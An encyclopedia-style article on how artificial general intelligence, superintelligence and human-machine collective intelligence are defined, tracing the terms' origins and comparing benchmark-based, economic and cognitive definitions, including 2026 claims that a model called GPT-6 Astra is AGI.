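# Artificial general intelligence, superintelligence and collective human-machine intelligence: definitions, differences and portrayals in fiction

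## The three ideas and where the terms came from

Artificial general intelligence, superintelligence and human-machine collective intelligence are three kinds of advanced intelligence discussed in research, philosophy and fiction about the future of computing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system roughly as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. For example, the same office software could do a firm's accounts, settle a customer's complaint and learn an unfamiliar job, much as a new employee would.

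Superintelligence is intelligence far beyond that of humans in virtually all domains. An artificial system with such intelligence is called an artificial superintelligence (ASI). An imaginary example is a system that gives better medical advice than all the specialists in a hospital combined, and is just as far ahead of the hospital's lawyers, accountants and architects in their own fields.

A human-machine collective is a network of people and machines that solves problems as a unit, whatever its level of capability. Many drivers belong to one. Each driver and phone has only part of the information about traffic. The phones report how fast they are moving, software combines the reports into a traffic map, and the drivers change their routes, which changes the next round of reports.

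AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability, while "human-machine collective" describes what a system consists of. So the three don't form a single ranking, though people often present them as increasingly advanced tiers.

### Narrow and general AI

Narrow AI performs well in only one domain. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. AlphaZero, a later Google program, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, which makes it slightly less narrow, as *AI as IA* (2025) points out.

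A system's breadth is separate from its strength. Musser illustrates this in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text), which were general but barely articulate.

Sources differ slightly on whether a superintelligence must be general. *AI as IA* follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in calling Deep Blue and AlphaZero "domain-specific" superintelligences, though it also says that superintelligence in the strict sense includes generality. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, keeps to the strict sense. It excludes the Go program AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in a single domain.

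The usual categories of narrow AI, AGI and ASI combine breadth and strength. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) sorts AI into these categories by the scope of its tasks and its performance on them. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more careful version, the "Levels of AGI" grid, in 2023. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces it. The grid has one column for narrow systems and one for general systems, with rows from Level 0 (no AI) to Level 5 (superhuman, meaning better than 100% of humans). AlphaFold, AlphaZero and the chess engine Stockfish are in the narrow column at Level 5. ASI is in the general column at the same level, marked "not yet achieved".

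Two columns may be too few. The 2024 paper adds a "broad" column between them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to treating generality as a yes-or-no property and propose five degrees of it.

None of this covers a network of people and machines. The grid uses people only as a standard of comparison, since a system's level depends on how many humans it outperforms. If a radiologist reads scans with the help of a program, the pair's performance could be measured, but the pair is neither an AI system nor a human, so it belongs in no cell. Scoring it against humans would also put a human on both sides of the comparison.

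A milder form of the same difficulty arises with machines alone. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing AI systems with a sample of adults on ten cognitive faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention. They recommend testing each system with its built-in tools, because the underlying model is often hard to separate from them and people do not use it on its own anyway. They concede that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its tools, which they liken to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

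### How capable is it, and what is it made of?

For any of these systems, it helps to consider how capable it is separately from what it is made of.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, deliberately separated the question of capability from that of composition. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among them. He left open whether it would be conscious and what it would be made of. It could be a digital computer, an ensemble of networked computers, cultured brain tissue "or what have you".

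Bostrom limited this openness, however, by saying that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences. He gave two reasons. The first was that such bodies do much worse than a single brain in many fields, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The second was that they are not intellects at all. A body could presumably overcome the first objection by becoming more capable, but it is less obvious what would overcome the second, which is about what sort of thing it is.

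Genewein and colleagues instead set the threshold for ASI above what large groups of human experts can achieve, regardless of whether the ASI counts as one mind or many. They note that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances of one program running in parallel, as today's language models already do, which makes it hard to say whether it is an individual or a group.

The term "human-machine collective", by contrast, specifies what a system is made of but not how capable it is. Two people using a search engine to attempt a crossword are a human-machine collective, and so is a hypothetical worldwide network that outthinks every university on Earth. The network would also be a collective superintelligence, which is a superintelligence made up of many lesser minds working together, whether human, artificial or both.

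### From "Real AI" to AGI

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races that Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. METR's *AGI*, a short overview from an organisation that evaluates AI models, dates the conference to November of that year. Gubrud mainly worried about self-replicating factories that could build an arsenal in days. He saw advanced AI as a second route to the same danger, because an economy that no longer needed human brains could run its own war production "without delay or resistance".

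The definition fits that worry. Gubrud meant AI that equals or outdoes the human brain "in complexity and speed", can pick up general knowledge and reason with it, and could serve in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations" where people would otherwise have to do the thinking. The test was replacement, in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle. Such systems did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious. (When Burnell and colleagues quote the definition in 2026, the words "industrial or military" have dropped out, and with them most of the original setting.)

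Gubrud also doubted that machines would stop for long at the human level. A computer that reasoned as well as a person would not get tired, would have direct access to databases and fast calculation, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability", he wrote. The passage is mostly about capability, but it also touches on composition, since he imagined armies of such machines working in networks on large problems.

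The phrase did not catch on then. It came back a few years later, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense, as he explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizazz but used it. He learned of Gubrud's paper only afterwards.

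Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same thing as AGI, and gives two objections to the term. The natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", which seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built existing systems such as Deep Blue, which was strong at chess. Philosophers were also already using the phrase differently. John Searle had used it for the thesis that a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Kurzweil avoided the insult by pairing "strong" with "narrow", and *Embodied Intelligence* (2025) credits him with introducing the term "narrow AI" in 2005.

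The participants give slightly different dates. Goertzel puts the exchange of emails in "2002 or so" and the book in 2005. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, put the coinage in 2001 and the book in 2007. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote in *Artificial general intelligence* that the work they were collecting had never had a name and that they were giving it one.

Unlike Gubrud's description of AGI, their book's does not mention replacing workers. It requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was created. Goertzel has never been fully content with the term AGI, because he says no real intelligence will be totally general, although some are more general than others. But he likes its echo of the "g factor", the general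 ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests.

For some years, only a small group used the term AGI, and they felt out of step with their field. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked of building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". Once companies adopted the term, people began using it in different ways. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean ASI, and that others mean something else, such as whether a machine is conscious.

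### From "ultraintelligent machine" to superintelligence

The idea of a machine far more intelligent than people had a name three decades before AGI did. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Good's definition but mostly wrote of "superhuman intelligence" and only occasionally used "superintelligence". Bostrom made "superintelligence" the central term of a paper he wrote in 1997, the year of Gubrud's paper. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the term standard.

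Good defined a machine, while Bostrom defined an intellect, so Bostrom's definition could include cultured brain tissue, which Good's would exclude. The term "artificial superintelligence" restores the restriction to machines. Other labels came and went in the meantime. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes one of them in its collection of definitions: "AI+", the philosopher David Chalmers's term for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

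### Vinge's four routes

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, prepared his essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. The essay's main claim was that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence. Vinge called this event the Singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would fail beyond it, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The essay contains all three ideas but uses the present name for only one. Gubrud cited it four years later.

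Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- The interfaces between computers and people might become so intimate that the users themselves could reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

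All four of Vinge's routes lead to the same level of capability, but they differ in what the result is made of: a machine, a network of machines and people, a person closely joined to a machine, or a person alone. Vinge mentioned human-level AI only in his comment on the awake computer. He remarked that most of the controversy was about whether a machine could equal a person, and that if it could, there was little doubt that people could build something more intelligent shortly afterwards. The other three routes do not include a human-level machine as a step. By contrast, the four pathways in Genewein and colleagues' report all start from AGI, and the collectives in them consist of AI agents.

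The waking network, which is related to what other writers call the global brain, is easily confused with the intimate interface. The network combines many people and computers into one new entity, while the interface makes each user more capable. Vinge grouped the two under "Intelligence Amplification", or IA, which he contrasted with AI. He thought IA was probably the easier road to superhuman ability, because evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in humans, and that it was under way without most of its developers noticing. He guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any existing written intelligence test.

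Several of his proposals were modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a human and a computer, to find out whether a person using a strong program could play better than the program alone. He wanted decision-support software in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user. He suggested treating a group of colleagues on a local network as a "combination organism" and working out rules of order for it. He thought the Internet, as a joint human and machine tool, was progressing fastest and might bring on the Singularity before anything else. As evidence, he cited Usenet, a discussion network where administrators traded fixes. He believed the computer systems of the day would break down under their own complexity without its "group mind".

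Vinge had hoped that IA would be clearly safer than AI, but admitted that he could not show it. Amplifying a few individuals might create "a rather sinister elite". People also have a long evolutionary history of deadly competition, which a machine built from scratch might lack.

He also distinguished two forms of superhuman intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like a human one running much faster. "Strong superhumanity" is a difference in kind, which he illustrated by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of doggy living. He thought a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably be a society of many components, some very competent on their own. These components could exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and pieces of a self could be copied and merged, so a self might grow or shrink to fit the problem.

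## What counts as artificial general intelligence

Defining an AGI as a machine roughly as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks leaves open which person and which tasks. Published definitions differ on this, so a machine can meet one but not another. There are four main types, based on the paid work a machine could do, how each of its mental abilities compares with a person's, how efficiently it learns something unfamiliar, or how it ranks among people who already have a given skill.

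### Economic definitions

In OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like Gubrud's 1997 definition, this one is based on the ability to do people's jobs.

The charter does not include a test, but *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes one that would suit it, the "Economic Turing Test" of Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes the test for a job if it does the work and gets hired without revealing that it is an AI. Mann prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI, and would say that transformative AI has arrived once AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

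An economic definition has the advantage that people already measure the value of work. But Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues point out in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. They add that a machine might be able to do a job but never do it, perhaps because the law reserves it for humans.

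Another flaw in the definition is that machines can stop meeting it simply because the economy changes. In a country where most people work on farms, autonomous machines would meet the definition if they ran the farms better than people could. If the country's workers later moved to office jobs, the same machines would no longer qualify.

For several years, the meaning of AGI had legal consequences. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) begins in 2019, when OpenAI made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. The wording of OpenAI's charter was too loose to establish when that had happened. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 that AGI would exist only when OpenAI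 had systems able to earn the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

A test based on profit can count systems that aren't generally intelligent and miss ones that are. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. Conversely, a machine as capable as any person might earn very little if competitors offered an equally capable one for free.

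In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, but Microsoft would have kept a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even those developed after AGI. The companies changed the terms again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft's licence still lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison reasonably infers from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies.

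### Cognitive profiles

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a system with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten domains from it, give each one 10% of the total score, and test AI systems on tasks like those psychologists set people. One task is to say whether a shopper would know that the crisps in a closed can are mouldy. Another is to summarise the ending of a draft novel that the user shared the day before.

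They published scores for two OpenAI models:

| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
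| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are out of date, but in August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no newer models. Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, estimates a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja gave this forecast in Khoja and Hiscott's essay *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) and has since reaffirmed it.

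GPT-5's scores are uneven, with full marks in mathematics and none in storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such gaps by using one ability to make up for another, which they call "capability contortions". For instance, a model that cannot form lasting memories can reread a huge transcript of earlier work each time it answers. This looks like memory but takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context.

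Their total score can also hide gaps. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for storing memories. It would have a kind of amnesia and would need its job explained again every day. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total. They also concede that a score of 100% describes someone who has mastered everything on the list, which many people with degrees have not done.

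The framework that Burnell and colleagues proposed in March 2026 scores a system separately on ten faculties and gives no total score. Eight of the faculties are basic, such as perception, learning and attention. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic ones. An evaluator would first test the system on tasks kept private, so that its developer could not have trained it on them. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks under the same conditions, and the evaluator would calculate the percentage of them that the system beat in each faculty.

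Burnell and colleagues describe two levels of performance but do not say which result would count as AGI. A system above the human median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. One at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample at anything tested.

Even the first landmark is harder to reach than it sounds. Half of all people are above the median in any one faculty, but if the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The true share must be larger, because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. The landmark would still exclude many people who clearly have general intelligence.

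### Two machines that score 70%

Suppose one machine gets full marks in seven of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains and zero in the other three, while a second gets 70% in every domain. Both have a total of 70%. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that such totals are misleading because an ordinary average lets strengths cancel out weaknesses. He suggests a family of averages that do so less and less:

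$$AGI_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in each of the $n$ domains, and $p$ sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. With $p = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary average. With $p = 0.5$, it averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result. The first machine's roots are seven tens and three zeros, which average 7, so it scores 49%. The second machine scores 70% for every value of $p$. As $p$ approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean (multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root), and the first machine's score falls almost to zero.

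Fourati's overall measure is the average of these results from $p = -1$ to $p = 1$. By this measure the second machine keeps its 70%, and the first gets a little over 21%. The same calculation lowers GPT-4 from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Fourati uses a total for GPT-5 that is one point higher than the one in the table above.)

The two machines have the same total, but the second is more general. It could make some attempt at almost any task, while the first could not do any task that needed one of its three missing abilities.

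Fourati's measure has problems of its own. A single zero would reduce some of these averages to zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the results depend partly on his choice of number. The measure also treats all zeros alike. A person who is deaf and blind would score zero for much of visual and auditory processing, which would severely lower their overall score. Yet Helen Keller, who was both, wrote a dozen books and was obviously generally intelligent. A machine that could neither reason nor remember anything new would be far more limited, even with the same number of zeros. To judge how general a machine is, one has to know which abilities it lacks and whether it can compensate for them.

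### Learning efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough data or practice. A person may play a new board game decently after fifty games, while a program needs millions. If the two then play equally well, they would get the same score on a test of skill.

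Chollet defined intelligence instead as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for what a system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. As Fletcher and Khan explain, the evidence for AGI on this view would be competence in unfamiliar conditions after little preparation, and a long list of tasks that a system can do would not be enough.

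To test for this, Chollet devised a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the second grid follows from the first by some rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules involve only simple ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so knowing more facts should not help. The models of 2025 did poorly on a harder second version. GPT-5 Pro solved about 18% of it, according to Fourati, when GPT-5's total score in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework was 57%.

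The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games without instructions, in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes it as the lowest common denominator of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. It is hard to say exactly what such a test measures, because a model's score can depend on the software connecting it to the games. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

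Chollet's measure and OpenAI's definition can disagree because Chollet's is about the ability to acquire skills, while OpenAI's is about having them. A bright ten-year-old learns new games, words and social rules from very few examples, so the child is highly intelligent by Chollet's measure but could do hardly any of the work in OpenAI's definition. A machine that can practise nearly every trade, but needed thousands of lifetimes of text to learn them, would do badly by Chollet's measure because its learning was so inefficient, yet an employer might readily call it AGI.

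### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues' 2023 grid, introduced in the previous section, classifies systems by the level they have reached rather than simply as AGI or not. The examples below are a selection from the grid.

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
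| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None (this would be ASI) |

Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, is the only entry in which humans do the work, and it counts as general but not as AI.

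A system's level is the one it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, so a general system at Level 1 may be at Level 3 in a few things. Morris and colleagues do not specify what share counts as "most", but they expect it to be very high and short of 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. Proving that a system falls short is easier, because it only takes finding things that people can typically do and the system cannot.

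Other definitions of AGI fall far apart on the grid. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's definition at about Level 4 and think Level 2, "Competent AGI", best matches many others. Some researchers' claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI because of their breadth belongs at Level 1.

Level 2 is more demanding than the word "competent" suggests, because the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. For writing English, the comparison group is adults who are fluent and literate in English. For contract law it would similarly be lawyers, and for organic chemistry, chemists. No individual is as good as the median practitioner in most skilled occupations, so no individual would reach Level 2 as a general intelligence, and a machine that did would have a wider range of skills than any human.

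Percentiles also do not show how consistently a system performs. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave leading models questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly, but on average they got all four questions in a related set right 85.8% of the time.

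### Which human sets the standard?

Nearly all of these definitions compare machines with people, but people's abilities vary widely. Fletcher and Khan note that companies' definitions could refer to the best human at each task, a randomly chosen person, or an average of everyone.

The lowest of the common standards for AGI is the ability to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, has long described it this way. He now calls this "Minimal AGI", to distinguish it from a fuller kind that could do everything human minds have managed. A machine that wins mathematics prizes but fails at something almost anyone can do is not yet a minimal AGI. Great musical composition is not required, because most people can't do it.

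Burnell, Legg and colleagues would compare machines with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Hendrycks and colleagues set a somewhat higher standard, a single well-educated adult, and explicitly reject comparing a machine with the combined knowledge of all educated people. Morris and colleagues compare the machine with different skilled adults for different tasks, which raises the standard again. A definition collected in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* sets a still higher standard, requiring a machine to be better than the smartest humans at all human cognitive skills.

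Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, also sets a high standard for AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so a machine that lacks something the brain can do is not yet fully general.

The musical ability a machine would need to count as AGI depends on the definition. To meet Legg's minimal standard, it might have to recognise a familiar tune and notice when someone sings it badly. Hendrycks and colleagues test whether it can keep a beat and say which of two notes is higher. At Level 2 of Morris and colleagues' grid, it would have to match the median trained musician. Under Hassabis's definition, the required abilities include everything Bach's mind could do.

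### Bodies, continual learning and consciousness

Most of these definitions do not require a body. Morris and colleagues say that physical skills make a system more general but are not a prerequisite for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its "actuators or sensors". One exception is a set of five challenges by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which includes working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Economic definitions are unclear about this because much valuable work is physical. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work in its definition, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

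The requirement that an AGI be able to learn has more support. Goertzel and Pennachin already included it in their 2007 book, and Chollet's definition concerns only learning. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new skills a key prerequisite, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use.

The sources differ on whether the learning has to last. After training, many AI systems can still learn things within a conversation, but they forget them when it ends. In Hendrycks and colleagues' framework, a system that cannot keep new knowledge loses the 10% of the score given for long-term storage, so it can never reach 100%. Burnell and colleagues address the matter only in a footnote, which says that AI systems *should* be able to learn and retain new skills over time to be truly adaptive. OpenAI's charter does not mention learning. A machine that learned nothing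 after its release could satisfy the charter if it outperformed people at most work, although it would have to be replaced as the work changed.

None of the four families requires consciousness. Morris and colleagues exclude it because they define AGI by what a system can do, not by the processes inside it, and because scientists have no agreed way to establish whether a machine is conscious. Some definitions do include abilities that sound similar to consciousness. Burnell and colleagues, for example, list metacognition, which includes knowing how reliable one's own answers are. But researchers can test this by comparing a system's confidence with its results, whether or not the system has any experiences.

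### Does the term have a stable meaning?

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AGI" has no stable meaning. If they are right, a company can announce that AGI is close or has arrived without making a claim that others could check.

OpenAI's own usage supports them. Besides the charter's definition and the reported profit figure, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* gives a third version, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI. When the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither specified a definition or a test, as AGI Society pointed out.

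Fletcher and Khan add that companies have an interest in how AGI is defined, because each definition draws attention to certain abilities and supports a certain business model. They suspect that the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft may have rewarded delay and ambiguity. Elon Musk, who had the opposite interest, claimed in a lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 had already achieved a form of AGI.

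The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has answered the criticism that the term AGI is vague by comparing progress towards AGI with driving to the Bay Area. The region around San Francisco has no exact border, and residents may disagree about whether an outlying town belongs to it, but a driver setting out from New York can still head for it and be sure that Nebraska is not in it. Similarly, the term AGI has no exact boundary, but it clearly excludes a pocket calculator and clearly includes a machine that could do everything a human mind can do.

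This is a good answer to the complaint that AGI has no sharp boundary, but a less convincing one to the complaint that people use the term for different things. Defining the city limits precisely doesn't help a driver who doesn't know whether "Portland" means the one in Oregon or the one in Maine. Some of the disagreement about AGI is likewise about which meaning is intended. The bright child and the slow-learning machine each clearly satisfy one definition and clearly fail another, so they are not borderline cases of a single idea.

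The choice of definition matters more as AI systems approach human abilities. When every system was obviously less capable than people at most things, none qualified as AGI under any of the definitions. Once a system can do much of what people do but still has serious gaps, it meets some definitions and not others, so whether it is AGI depends on which definition is being used.

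## Whether the AI systems of 2026 are AGI

In September 2026 two of the best-known people in the AI industry said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He put the claim itself more tentatively, leaving readers to decide for themselves and adding, "I think we're there" (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). In an interview recorded before the launch, he thought the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

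Three days after the launch, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, posted that AGI had arrived, crediting Astra and mentioning the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train it (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026). But Huang had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March (Fortune, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, 2026), so his standard for AGI can't depend on anything new in Astra.

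Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. By December, OpenAI was offering GPT-6.2 Astra, whose main rivals were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. The September claims were about the original Astra, so the relevant results are those of that model.

### What Astra can do

On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since 1950. It concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. These are some of Astra's scores:

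| Test | What it involves | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating computer programs | 72.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions, with tools allowed | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Professional tasks | 41.4% |

These percentages can't be compared directly because the designers of each test choose how hard to make it. A score of 41% on one test could be a greater achievement than 97% on another. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld, but it uses a version of the test that works without the internet and gives credit for partly finished tasks, so the score is not the percentage of tasks that Astra completed.

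Astra was not the best model at everything. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65% on Humanity's Last Exam. It also scored five points higher than Astra on an overall index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. If Astra's general performance makes it an AGI, then Fable 5.1 is probably one too.

The AGI Society also included ten tasks from a bet that Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made in December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice. As Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, describe them, four tasks need the abilities of an ordinary adult, such as following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh.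 Two need those of an expert, such as writing a legal brief without inventing any cases. The other four are at the limit of what the most capable people can do:

- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

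To pass eight of the ten tasks, a system must do at least two of the last four. Hardly any human could do that, let alone the other six. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reasonably objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. Marcus and Brundage agreed only that passing would be strong evidence of generality, so a system that fails could still be general.

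On the day Astra was released, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That may soon be out of date for the task on proofs. Within days, OpenAI disclosed that Astra had formalised and verified a proof about the equations of fluid flow, but the bet requires success on every one of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

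### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public tried the test's games before the test launched, and that people can solve all of them. The test measures how few actions a player needs as well as whether the player succeeds, so trying every button until something works gets a poor score.

Astra's two scores come from the same model with different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what it can see, do and remember. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets Astra write notes and carry them forward, but the rest of the model's reasoning is lost between requests, as if a chess player had to reconstruct a plan from notes before every move. OpenAI's harness keeps that hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so the model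 can keep using them.

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, in a run that cost about $26,000, and 99.9% with OpenAI's harness, in a run that cost about $19,000. Astra still scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none". That run presumably produced little hidden reasoning for the harness to keep, so much of the benefit probably came from how the harness handles long conversations.

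ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. But people don't forget their reasoning after every move, so OpenAI's harness arguably gives a fairer comparison with people. OpenAI says its settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, and any developer can use the same features. A harness that contained hints about the games would be different, because some of the intelligence would then belong to the programmers who wrote it.

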